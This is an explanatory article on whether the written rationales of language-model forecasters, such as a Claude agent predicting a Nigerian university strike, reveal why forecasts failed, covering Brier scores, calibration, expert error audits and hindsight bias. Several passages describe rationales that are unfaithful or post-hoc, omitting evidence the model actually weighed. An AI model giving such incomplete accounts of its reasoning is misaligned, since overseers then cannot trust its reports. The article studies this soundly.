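# Whether written forecast rationales reveal why a language model erred

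## What does a forecast rationale record, and when is a forecast an error?

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. Since at least 2022, researchers have used these models as forecasters. They ask the model about a future event, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by December, and it returns a probability. It usually also returns a *rationale*, an explanation for the reader that accompanies the final probability and looks much like the note a human analyst would attach to a prediction.

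Analysts try to explain a model's worst forecasts by reading the rationales, finding flaws such as reliance on a rumour or a politician's promise taken literally, and sorting the failures into error categories. This procedure may not uncover why a forecast went wrong. The same model generates both the forecast and the rationale, and the rationale is not guaranteed to describe how the model produced the forecast.

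### One forecast from question to outcome

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) prints a complete forecast by an *agent*, a model that searches for and reads documents over several steps before it forecasts. The underlying model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers already knew the outcome, but the model's training data ended before the question opened in October 2025, and the agent could search only a stored collection of web pages.

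The question was whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities (ASUU) would declare a nationwide strike lasting at least seven consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Under its long resolution criteria, the rules that fix in advance what counts as a yes, the union's national leadership had to declare the strike, and it had to run for 168 hours without a break. A strike that began before 15 October did not count, even if it continued past that date. This rule mattered because the union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October.

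The agent ran ten searches and opened seven news pages, and the transcript includes its thoughts between these steps. In one, it concluded that the warning strike already satisfied the criteria, but two turns later it noticed the start date and dropped the idea. The pages reported progress in talks on five of the union's seven demands. They also quoted a threat from the union's president, Chris Piwuna, that a next phase of action "will be total and there will be no going back".

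The agent then gave its final answer, 72%, with a rationale of several paragraphs. In it, the agent argued mainly from the union's planned sequence (ultimatum, warning strike, indefinite strike), Piwuna's threat and the union's past strikes. It weighed these against the progress in the talks and concluded that the case for escalation was stronger.

The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government on 23 December. No qualifying strike took place, so the question's *resolution*, or settled outcome, was No. A second run of the same agent had given 75%, and a more elaborate forecasting system from the same researchers had given 30%.

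### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure of such forecasts is the *Brier score*: the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. With *p* for the probability, *o* for the outcome and *N* for the number of questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. The 72% forecast of a strike that did not happen scores (0.72 − 0)² = 0.518, and the 30% forecast scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. Because the error is squared, a probability 2.4 times as high gives a score almost six times as high. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1.

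Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for weather forecasts. His version added up the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, and on his scale the 72% forecast would score about 1.04. He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they thought. A little algebra shows why it has this property. Suppose the evidence supports a probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The score to expect, before anyone knows the outcome, is

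p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself.

### When a bad score is an error

A *miss* is a forecast that scored badly, whether through faulty judgment or bad luck. An *error* is a faulty judgment, in which the stated probability differs from the one the available evidence supported. Suppose a forecaster says 20%, and 20% is the best estimate anyone could make. The event will still happen one time in five, and the forecast will then score 0.64, worse than the strike forecast's 0.518, even though the forecaster made no error. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own hard questions may have been like this, with an excellent forecast of 20% for an event that happened.

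Nobody observes the probability that the evidence supported, only how the question resolved, and a single resolution carries little information. If the right probability of an ASUU strike was either 30% or 72%, a No was 2.5 times as likely under 30% as under 72% (0.70 against 0.28). Someone who began with even odds between the two should end up about 71% confident in the lower one. That is some evidence that 72% was too high, but far from proof.

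A set of forecasts can be checked for *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the questions to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 20%, about a fifth resolve yes. Brier made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. But calibration is a property of the whole set, so it can't show whether any one forecast was an error. Suppose ten questions all receive 20%, but the evidence supported 40% for five of them and 0% for the other five. On average two of the ten events happen, matching the stated 20%, yet every forecast was off by 20 percentage points.

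A forecast can also score well despite an error in its reasoning. A model may give an event a 90% probability because it misread an article, and the event may happen anyway. An analyst who reviews only the worst scores will miss such errors, a gap that Liptay and colleagues acknowledge in their own review.

So to call the 72% an error, an analyst needs something besides the outcome, ideally evidence that the agent had at the time and handled badly. There may be such evidence for the strike. At the press conference where Piwuna made his threat, he also announced that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one, so the decision that the forecast relied on had not yet been made. An analyst has to look beyond the rationale to find out whether the agent had come across this announcement.

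### Trace, search log and rationale

An agent produces three texts, which are easy to confuse because researchers may print them as a single transcript, as they did for the strike forecast. The *search log* lists the queries the agent ran and the pages it opened. The *reasoning trace* is the longer text that the model generates before its final answer, including its intermediate thoughts. The rationale comes last, with the probability.

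The search log is the most reliable of these for what it covers, because the software that runs the searches can record each one without relying on the model's own description of its work. It is also good evidence of what the agent never looked for. It does not show how much a page affected the forecast once the agent had read it.

The trace of the strike forecast contains two things that the rationale leaves out. The agent misread the start date early on, and an intermediate thought paraphrases Piwuna's reservation that the union "will meet again after the two-week period". Without the trace, an analyst might attribute the missing reservation to poor research, but the agent had found it and omitted it from the final analysis.

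Outsiders rarely see the whole trace of a commercial model. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Developers get a summary written by a different model. On Anthropic's newer models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it, while Opus 4.6 returns one by default. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning either, and developers must request a summary. Google's Gemini models likewise return only "thought summaries", and only when a developer switches them on.

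The main exception is models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions for one such family, whose operators can see the full chain of thought.

For most commercial systems, then, an analyst works from the rationale, perhaps a search log, and at best a second model's summary of the reasoning trace. Even the strike transcript may be incomplete. The researchers ran Opus 4.6 with its thinking mode on, and if Anthropic's current rules already applied, they may have seen some of the model's reasoning only as a summary.

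### What an analyst can claim

Suppose an analyst reads the strike rationale and writes that the model erred because it took a union leader's threat at face value. That statement makes three claims, each needing stronger support than the last.

The weakest claim is that *the text contains a flaw*. Anyone can check this by comparing the rationale with its sources. Piwuna said that if the union moved to a next phase, that phase would be total. The rationale reproduces this threat without the condition. That omission would be a flaw even if the union had gone on strike in November.

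A stronger claim is that *the flaw is consistent with the probability*, meaning that the argument, flaw included, supports a number like the one the model gave. This is true of the strike forecast, because reading a conditional threat as a plan makes a strike look more likely, and 72% was on the high side. If the agent had misread the threat in the same way but answered 15%, the misreading could hardly explain the answer.

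The strongest claim is that the flaw caused the agent's probability. It implies that if the agent had read the threat correctly, with everything else the same, its forecast would have been appreciably lower. The rationale can't show whether this is true, because it gives other reasons for a high forecast: the union's record of following warning strikes with indefinite ones, the branches that had voted to carry on, and the ten weeks left in the window. Any of these might have kept the forecast near 72% after the correction. A factor the rationale doesn't mention might also have influenced the forecast.

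To explain why a model erred, an analyst has to show what caused its forecast. Finding a flaw in the rationale that is consistent with the forecast can be useful as a review of the argument, but it doesn't establish that the flaw caused the forecast.

A second case from Liptay and colleagues shows that an omission in a rationale may not fully explain an error. The question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-stalled bill on the circular economy by the end of 2025. The agent gave a 30% chance, and the house approved the bill twelve days before Brazil hosted COP30, the UN climate summit. Neither the agent's 17 searches nor its rationale mentioned the summit. In a second run, the agent did come across the summit but still gave only 35%. The runs also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause, but it does make it less likely that the missing search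 was the whole explanation. The low weight the agent gave the summit in the second run is a rival explanation.

### Consistent, faithful and post-hoc

Three terms describe how a rationale can relate to the forecast probability. The examples use an invented question about whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June.

A rationale is *consistent* when its argument supports the probability given with it. For example, a rationale that cites falling inflation and a hint from the bank's governor is consistent with a forecast of 85% but not with one of 15%.

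A rationale is *faithful* when it reports what produced the probability. Suppose the model read a page that quoted a betting market at 85% and copied that figure. A rationale that discusses only inflation would be unfaithful because it omits the market price, even if it is consistent.

This use of the word follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on explanations of language software. It distinguishes faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the software reached the prediction. This may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt the explanation.

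A *post-hoc justification* is a set of reasons written for an answer that was already settled. Suppose a model would have answered 85% as soon as it had read the question. It then writes three paragraphs on inflation and ends with 85%, as it would have after any other three paragraphs. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning that comes before an answer need not have caused it.

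They also warn against treating post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning as the same thing. The governor's hint might have fixed the forecast at 85% before the rationale was written, and the rationale might still correctly name the hint. Conversely, reasoning that did influence the answer can omit some of what influenced it.

A careful reader can judge consistency from the rationale and the number alone. Faithfulness is harder to judge because nobody can directly observe how a model arrives at a decision, so researchers use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions and might capture different aspects of faithfulness, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions, so two sound tests can disagree about the same rationale.

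## How are error categories drawn from rationales, and what have they found?

To sort a model's misses, analysts usually choose which forecasts to read, read the rationales, define each recurring kind of flaw, label each miss, and count the labels. An *error category* is one of these labels, such as "overweights rumours", and is meant to name the cause of the miss.

Each step involves a choice that affects the count. Analysts can read only the worst forecasts or a sample of all forecasts, and they can do the reading themselves or give it to another model. They can define the categories in advance or as they read. They can allow several labels per miss or only one, and they can include or omit a label for a reasonable forecast that was unlucky.

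The wording of a label can also imply that a flaw caused the forecast when the analyst has evidence only that the text contains the flaw, or that the flaw is consistent with the probability. For example, anyone can check whether a rationale cites an unconfirmed report, but the label "overweights rumours" means that the report moved the probability further than it should have. The rationale alone doesn't show how far the report moved the probability or how far it should have.

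Analysts can at least check whether their labels are reproducible. Two people label the same misses separately, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers choose the same label for 15 of 24 misses, or 62.5%. With five equally common labels, they would agree 20% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.625 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.53, which is moderate agreement. A high kappa would show that readers see the same flaw in the text, but not that the flaw produced the forecast. None of the three studies described below reports kappa.

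### Experts read 130 poor forecasts

The strike forecast comes from Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a benchmark that Liptay and colleagues built at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. It has 1,417 yes-or-no questions, mostly on policy, geopolitics and economics, which the researchers posed in October 2025 and resolved in December. It also stores about 10,000 web pages for each question. According to FutureSearch, 27.3% of the questions resolved yes.

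The Claude Opus 4.6 agent was the most accurate of four agents built on commercial models, with a Brier score of 0.131 (lower is better). The researchers also built the more elaborate system that gave the strike a 30% chance. It averages several runs, consults forecasts on related questions, and adjusts its probabilities based on past calibration, among other methods. On the 1,367 questions that all the systems completed, it scored 0.119 and the Opus agent scored 0.130.

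Human forecasting experts then read 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts, roughly the worst 5% by score and the 5% that fell furthest behind the better system. The researchers added the second group to avoid reading only about surprising events, although both groups still depend on how the questions resolved. The experts looked for significant errors of judgment, meaning those an expert human forecaster would be unlikely to make. The researchers also ran the agent a second time and kept only cases where both runs made the same error.

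The experts judged most of the 130 forecasts to be high quality. They found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 (18%) and nothing that serious in the other 106, even though these were among the agent's worst results.

Liptay and colleagues sort the errors into five kinds, and FutureSearch has published a blog post on each. The table gives one example of each kind from the paper or the posts. Each question covered events up to the end of 2025, and the agent could use only web pages from October or earlier.

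| Kind of error | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the most extreme version of an event | Will the US carry out a drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela? | 15% | Yes |
| Extends a historical pattern after its cause has gone | Will the EU amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again? | 95% | No |
| Makes a good analysis, then falls back on a cautious number | Will the UN Security Council adopt a Gaza ceasefire resolution without a US veto? | 8% | Yes |
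| Misjudges whether leaders will do what they say | Will the Nigerian university union declare a new nationwide strike? | 72% | No |
| Misses the incentives that leaders face | Will the US government announce its 2025 road-safety grants? | 25% | Yes |

In the first example of what the experts meant, FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* reports that the agent listed Venezuela's air defences, opposition in Congress and the lack of an invasion force, which were good reasons to doubt a major attack. But any strike would have counted, and in December a CIA drone hit an empty dock.

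Flaws of this kind are visible in the text, as is the one in the sanctions forecast. The EU had amended its sanctions every two or three months during 2025, and the agent expected the pattern to continue. In its own research, the agent had noted that September's package was comprehensive and might reduce the need for further action. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* points out that the agent set this aside because a long pause would break the pattern.

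Liptay and colleagues say the two kinds of error that concern leaders were the dominant failures. They don't report how many of the 24 errors belong to each kind, how many experts took part or how often the experts agreed, so readers can't check the ranking. They also acknowledge that BTF-2 contains many political questions, which gives an agent more chances to misread politicians than to make other mistakes.

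### One miss, two diagnoses

FutureSearch's posts also show that the same miss can fit two categories. In October 2025 President Trump ordered his envoy to stop all contact with Venezuela. The agent gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year, and in November Trump phoned President Maduro. FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* attributes the miss to gullibility, because the agent took Trump's announcement at face value. But Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, uses it as an example of excessive caution. He says the agent had identified how contact might resume and then gave a probability that contradicted its analysis.

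These diagnoses have different remedies. If the agent was gullible, it needs to be more sceptical of what politicians say, but if it was too cautious, it needs to trust its own analysis more.

A question about talks between Israel and Lebanon has the same problem. The agent gave a 3% chance that the two countries would announce direct negotiations, and they did so in December. One post says that the agent believed a Lebanese politician who declared that a US initiative had "collapsed". Another says that it considered only formal peace talks, when a much smaller step was enough.

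The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, and the peso fell by about 5%. One post classifies this error as extending a historical pattern too far. Schwarz lists it as an example of underconfidence, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 85%. A forecast of turnout in New York's mayoral election also appears under both labels.

All these labels come from one company writing about one agent. More than one may be right, since an agent can be both gullible and cautious. But an analyst can't tell by rereading the rationale which flaw lowered the forecast to 10%.

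### What the experts found in the strike forecast

The strike forecast is the paper's case study of an agent that misjudged whether a leader would follow through. According to the researchers, the agent mistook union president Chris Piwuna's threat of "total" action for a commitment when it was a bargaining position.

Their main evidence is a hedge that the agent paraphrased in its trace but left out of its rationale. The hedge was Piwuna's statement that the union would meet after the warning strike "to decide when to begin" an indefinite strike.

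The agent did leave this out, but its final analysis still treated the union's decision as pending. It mentions that the union's national council was meeting to evaluate the strike and that a declaration by the council was the most likely route to a yes. Piwuna's remark is also ambiguous. A meeting to decide *when* to begin a strike could mean that *whether* to strike was still open, as the researchers assume, or that it was nearly settled.

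The better system's rationale gives other reasons for a lower forecast. The union usually gave the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike, and Nigerian universities traditionally close for Christmas. The Opus agent considered neither. The systems also interpreted one piece of evidence in opposite ways. The Nigeria Labour Congress, a federation of trade unions, had given the government four weeks to meet the lecturers' demands. The better system took this as a chance for the lecturers to wait without losing face, while the Opus agent counted it as a reason to expect a strike because the federation was threatening to join in.

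The gap between 72% and 30% may have arisen because the agent took the threat too literally, misread the federation's ultimatum, or overlooked the grace period and the holidays. Some of the gap may also come from differences in how the two systems were built.

The experts' evidence is good support for the claim that the text contains a flaw, particularly because the researchers compared the rationale with the trace and the sources. It also supports the claim that the flaw is consistent with a high probability. The second run makes it less likely that the flaw was a one-off. But a flaw can appear in every run without much affecting the forecast probability. Liptay and colleagues say that the causal role of such factors is hard to isolate, since telling an agent to pay more attention to something doesn't ensure that it will.

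### The same questions with and without news

An analyst can get closer to the cause of an error by comparing forecasts of the same question made with and without extra information. Karkar and Chopra (2026) did this with news in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They began with about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025. They removed trivial or private questions, such as "Daily coinflip", and sampled 150 of the rest, 25 in each of six subject areas.

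GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each answered every question twice. The first time, they saw only the question and its creation date. The second time, they also saw up to ten news snippets from before that date. The prompt required reasons for and against, an initial probability, a check for overconfidence, and finally a yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1.

Overall, the news made little difference. The published percentages add up to 382 correct answers out of 600 without news and 373 with it. Changes within subjects were larger. Correct answers rose from 47 to 59 out of 100 on finance questions, but fell from 63 to 49 on entertainment and from 68 to 58 on technology.

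The study's Brier scores are harder to interpret. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. These figures can't both be right if the confidence is the probability of "yes". A correct answer would then have a squared error of at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so 22 correct and 3 wrong answers would average no more than 0.34. The scoring probably sometimes treated high confidence in "no" as a high probability of "yes", which would not affect the accuracy figures.

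Karkar and Chopra then read the responses and identified three ways news misled models, but they give no count for any of them. DeepSeek-R1 returned only an answer and a confidence, so they had no reasoning from it to read.

**Recency bias** means giving recent news too much weight compared with longer trends. The example is a question from 11 June 2025 about whether the S&P 500, an index of US shares, would be above 6,050 two days later. The model gave a 34% chance without news and 54% with snippets about the index approaching 6,000 and analysts raising their targets. The index did not close above 6,050.

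The published responses suggest another explanation. Without news, the model lacked the index's current level, so it considered several starting points and put the chance at 50–65% if the index was already at 6,000 or more. The snippets then placed the index near 6,000, and the new forecast fell between 50% and 65%. The model may only have filled in a missing fact and followed its earlier reasoning. Any error may lie in that reasoning, which treated a rise of 0.8% in two days as roughly an even bet. If the index typically moves by about 1% a day, the chance is closer to 30%.

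**Rumour overweighting** means relying on unconfirmed or speculative reports. Karkar and Chopra's example is a question about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. They write that the model changed from a confident no to a yes at 0.65 after reading that tariffs were "likely" to reach 150%. But the full response in their appendix is still a no, with the probability of yes rising from 12% to 42%, and they mark that answer as correct in their data.

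Even this rise may not be due to rumour. The model's response with news mentions recent increases to 125% and, by some reports, 145%, and a tariff already at 145% has much less far to go. The dates are also a problem, because the study was meant to exclude news published after a question was created. The response without news puts the start of the period at 11 April, yet the main text attributes the change to headlines from late April and May.

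**Definition drift** means that news changes what the model takes a term to refer to. In one example, the question was "Will MATS applications open in March?" Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens its applications around March, and gave 58%. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also abbreviated MATS. After reading them, the model reasoned that a trade show held in late March would open registration months earlier, and gave 35%. The applications opened in March.

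This is the most convincing of the three diagnoses. The model states the new interpretation when it restates the question, and almost all of its later reasoning depends on that interpretation. The text therefore contains a clear flaw that is consistent with the lower probability. The comparison also gives some evidence of cause, because the misreading is absent without the news.

The comparison changes all ten snippets at once. If a forecast moves, the snippets together probably moved it, though two runs of the same prompt might also differ. The comparison doesn't show which snippet was responsible, or whether it mattered because it was recent, was speculative, or contained a relevant fact. Karkar and Chopra have causal evidence about adding news, but none for the biases they name in the S&P and tariff forecasts.

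### A model labels the errors

Experts take a long time to read rationales, so one shortcut is to have a model read them. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) did this for forecasts of company takeovers. In merger arbitrage, an investor buys shares in a company after someone has announced a bid for it and profits if the deal closes, so the investor needs to know how likely that is.

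Their system's twelve research agents gather material on each deal from company filings, shareholder registers and other sources with reliable dates. They don't search the open web, which might reveal information from after the forecast date. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on past deals then estimates the probability of each outcome. In a test on 404 large deals announced between February and December 2025, the system made 1,115 forecasts at various dates. Its forecasts were more accurate than probabilities derived from share prices.

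The researchers took the 100 forecasts with the largest squared errors and had GPT-5 choose one main cause for each from a list of five:

| Cause | Definition | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, stale or incorrect context | The prompt lacked an up-to-date fact that mattered to the decision | 60 |
| Missed signal | The fact was in the prompt, but the model gave it too little weight | 20 |
| Miscalibration | The model found the right risks but gave the wrong probability | 17 |
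| Structural limit | An outside shock that nobody could have anticipated | 3 |
| Hallucination | The model introduced a false fact | 0 |

They conclude that most of the large errors came from missing information and not from faulty reasoning.

The list has no option for a reasonable forecast with an unlucky result. The closest is "structural limit", which covers only shocks that nobody could have anticipated. When a forecaster rightly gives deals an 85% chance, about one in seven will still fail, often for ordinary reasons, and GPT-5 had to assign a different cause to those misses. BTF-2's experts could report no serious error, and did so for four-fifths of the poor forecasts they read. The studies cover different subjects and set different standards, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the options available to the readers may explain part of the contrast.

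"Miscalibration" is also an odd label for a single miss, since calibration describes a set of forecasts.

The "missing context" label has better support because it concerns the input, which someone can check. In one case the system gave an 81% chance to a deal that failed, and the prompt didn't mention that a shareholder with more than 30% of the company could block it. In another, it gave 7% to a deal that went through, because the prompt described the deal as a rumour on the day the companies announced it. But Jajal and colleagues don't report that a person checked GPT-5's labels. GPT-5 may also have been assessing its own work, since the research agents that compiled the context ran on either GPT-5 or GPT-4.1.

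The researchers also say that in each of their examples the missing fact would have changed the conclusion. That is a causal claim, and the way to test it is to add the fact and run the forecast again. They report no such test on the 100 errors. They did edit the information on one example deal, with these results:

- with no change, the system gave an 82% chance of a good outcome for shareholders;
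- with a major shareholder opposed, it gave 54%;
- with an influential adviser to shareholders recommending a vote against the deal, it gave 73%;
- with rumours of financing problems, it gave 81%.

All the changes were in the expected direction, so the system responds to facts of this type. But the forecast stayed above 50% even with a major shareholder opposed. Supplying the missing fact might have improved many of the 60 forecasts without reversing them.

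The fine-tuned GPT-4o generates five forecasts, each with a draft report, and the median is the final probability. GPT-5 then checks the drafts against the sources and combines them into a single report. So the rationale an investor reads comes from a different model than the probability does. It may be more accurate about the deal as a result, but it is further removed from the process that produced the probability.

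The study offers fair but unchecked evidence that the prompts lacked important facts. It also describes the reasoning in its examples as coherent given the information in the prompt, which is the claim of consistency. The causal claim remains a plausible hypothesis.

### Ranking habits instead of labelling misses

All of this work starts from forecasts that went wrong, but Liptay and colleagues also compared the rationales for both good and bad forecasts on 1,367 questions to find out what the better system did differently. They used a list of ten forecasting habits from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on human forecasters. In a randomised trial, training people in these habits improved their accuracy by 6–12%.

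Gemini 3.1 Pro read each rationale and ranked the ten habits by prominence. One habit was the *pre-mortem*, imagining that the forecast has turned out wrong and asking why. It ranked in the top three for 37.8% of the better system's rationales, compared with 9.5% of the Opus agent's, 6.8% of the GPT-5.4 agent's and 4.3% of the Gemini agent's. Considering other perspectives ranked in the top three for 20.3% of the better system's rationales and 5.1% of the Opus agent's.

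This finding may largely reflect the format of the rationales rather than how good forecasters think. As Liptay and colleagues acknowledge, the better system wrote its rationales to an imposed structure and the other agents did not. An example of the better system's pre-mortems in Schwarz (2026), *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, comes from a section headed "Strongest Arguments for No". A system that has to fill in such a section every time will appear to run pre-mortems often, whether or not they affect its forecasts.

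The other agents' prompt instead asked for a brief rationale "summarizing your research and reasoning". Consistent with this, hunting for information ranked among the top three habits in 94.3% of the Opus agent's rationales, against 38.0% of the better system's. That left only two top-three places for the other nine habits in nearly all of the Opus agent's rationales. The human experts considered the comparison unrealistic for this habit and one other, and the researchers left both out of their chart, but the remaining eight had already been ranked against them.

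The ranking also rests on one model call per rationale and does not use the traces. An agent might consider how it could be wrong during its research but leave this out of its summary, much as the Opus agent left out Piwuna's hedge.

Schwarz says the researchers don't know whether the missing habits cause worse forecasts. The ranking supports the claim that most of the Opus agent's rationales contain no prominent pre-mortem, but it can't explain any particular miss. A more informative comparison, which the paper doesn't include, would hold the system and the format constant and test whether the Opus agent scored better on comparable questions when it wrote a pre-mortem.

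### Audits since BTF-2

FutureSearch has since released a third benchmark, BTF-3, with 2,386 questions, and tested newer models on it. It reports scores of 0.120 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.132 for Claude Opus 4.8. It has continued the ranking of habits and says a paper will follow, but it has not yet published an audit of reasoning errors. The five kinds of error therefore describe Opus 4.6, and nobody has shown whether its successors make the same mistakes.

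FutureSearch read traces from Opus 5's biggest wins to check whether the model had learned the outcomes in training. The important sources that Opus 5 cited in these forecasts all dated from before the questions. Most of the wins were forecasts that something would not happen by a deadline, which FutureSearch took as a sign of research skill. The dates are easy to verify, but judging which sources were important depends, like diagnosing a miss, on the agent's own account of its reasoning.

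*WorldReasoner* (2026) uses scores instead of labels. On 345 resolved questions, it separately measures whether the forecast was right, how good the agent's sources were, and how many key events the agent's reasoning included. The key events come from a graph that the researchers built for each question in hindsight. The event score applies equally to correct and incorrect forecasts, so it can identify a correct forecast with poor reasoning, which an audit of the worst-scoring forecasts would miss. But it measures whether an event appears in the agent's reasoning, and an agent can find an event and give it little weight, as the Opus agent did with the climate summit in its second run on the Brazilian bill.

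## Which false diagnoses would arise even if every rationale were accurate?

Even if every rationale accurately described how the model reached its forecast, an analyst could still misdiagnose the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts 72%, and a union leader's threat raised that forecast, as the rationale states. The analyst would know what produced the number, but the rationale wouldn't show that 72% was too high, or that forecasts made this way fail more often than others.

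### Bad luck produces convincing misses

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers all 1,417 questions in BTF-2, giving 700 forecasts of either 10% or 90% and 717 closer to 50%. About 70 of the 700 should miss, each with a Brier score of 0.81, and none of the other 717 could score as badly. An analyst who collected the worst 5%, or 71 forecasts, would be reading almost entirely forecasts that missed by chance.

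These misses would still look like errors. A rationale for a 10% forecast explains why the event is unlikely and usually mentions something that could cause it. When the event happens, that is often the cause, and the analyst can truthfully write that the model identified it but gave it little weight. But any 10% forecast gives little weight to the possible causes of the event. The same remark would fit most 10% forecasts for events that didn't happen, but analysts are unlikely to read those rationales.

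The Opus 4.6 agent's record may be close to this. Liptay and colleagues split each agent's Brier score into parts, one of which measures the penalty for stated probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies. For the Opus agent, this part was 0.005 out of 0.131. The rest combines uncertainty that no forecaster could remove with failures to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Some of it was probably avoidable, since the researchers' better system scored 0.011 lower on the questions both systems answered.

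The same researchers encountered this problem when they tested how hard their questions were. They took 200 questions that had been difficult for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, judging by its high Brier scores and the spread between its runs, and ran the Opus agent eight times on each. All eight forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 36 questions, only some were for 75, and none were for the other 89.

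Liptay and colleagues offer three explanations for results like these 89, and write that they can't distinguish between them:

- the stored web pages lacked the critical information;
- the question was too difficult for the agent;
- the forecast was good and the outcome was genuinely unlikely.

An analyst would want to improve the search in the first case, improve the agent's judgment in the second, and change nothing in the third. Running the agent more often doesn't help, because an agent that rightly answers 20% will tend to answer 20% in all eight runs. Bad luck is also more likely than usual here because the researchers chose questions partly for another model's poor scores, and surprising outcomes give every sensible forecaster a poor score.

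### Flaws in forecasts that turned out well

An analyst who suspects a particular flaw needs to know how often it appears in good forecasts. Here is an invented example with 70 misses and 1,000 good forecasts, in which the suspected flaw is reliance on unconfirmed reports:

| | Misses | Good forecasts | Share that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on unconfirmed reports | 40 | 570 | 6.6% |
| Does not | 30 | 430 | 6.5% |

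Forecasts with and without the flaw failed equally often, but someone who read only the misses would find the flaw in 40 of 70 and might well call it the model's leading error. If the same 70 misses had occurred but the flaw had appeared in only 200 of the good forecasts, the miss rate would have been 16.7% with the flaw and 3.6% without it, and the suspicion would have been reasonable.

Even the larger gap wouldn't prove that the flaw caused the misses. A model may cite unconfirmed reports mostly on questions with little solid information, which are harder to forecast anyway.

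None of the three audits of event forecasts described earlier compares how often its error labels apply to accurate and poor forecasts. Liptay and colleagues, whose experts read only poor forecasts, expect that a fuller analysis would find reasoning failures in accurate ones too. If so, we can't say that the 24 serious errors the experts found in 130 poor forecasts explain the agent's poor scores until someone has counted similar errors in its accurate forecasts.

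The missing comparison matters most for habits that usually help. Schwarz compares the agent's caution to the forecasters' adage that "things don't happen" and writes that it hurt the agent's scores, but his evidence is a handful of misses. Most BTF-2 questions resolved no, so leaning toward no would have improved most forecasts, and whether the agent leaned too far depends on its forecasts for all the questions. Similarly, FutureSearch claims that the agent trusts historical patterns too much, based on seeing this error more often than its reverse. But when a pattern held, the forecast scored well and did not attract an auditor's attention.

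In their study of forecasts with and without news, Karkar and Chopra illustrate recency bias with a missed S&P 500 forecast. But on finance questions, all four models were more accurate with news than without it, by 4 to 28 percentage points. Attention to recent news probably produced some of those gains as well as the S&P miss.

*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) shows what a comparison group can add, though on a different task. Models answered multiple-choice questions about series of numbers, and a model acting as judge filled in the same questionnaire about right and wrong answers. Among answers by models without a coding tool, the judge marked 1,147 as using an unsuitable overall strategy, and 88% of these were wrong. The published accuracy figures imply that only about 18% of the remaining answers were wrong. This difference is much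 better evidence of a harmful flaw than any count of misses.

The prompt gave the judge the correct answer to each question, which is a serious weakness. Seeing that an answer was wrong may have made the judge more likely to rate the strategy behind it as unsuitable, so some of the gap may come from this bias and not from the strategies.

### Readers who know the outcome

Two biases could affect someone judging a failed forecast. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened, which can make a neglected clue look obvious. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by the information available at the time, which can make an ordinary weighing of evidence look careless.

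The effect can be strong among experts, including medical teachers. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam each assessed six fictitious cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient recovered or the trainee turned out to have missed the right diagnosis. Each supervisor saw three good endings and three bad ones.

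The supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average score for the same reasoning was a pass or a fail depending on the outcome in the last paragraph. The supervisors also made more negative points when the case ended badly, about 2.4 per case compared with 1.8. When the supervisors scored the trainees again after writing their feedback, the averages didn't change significantly.

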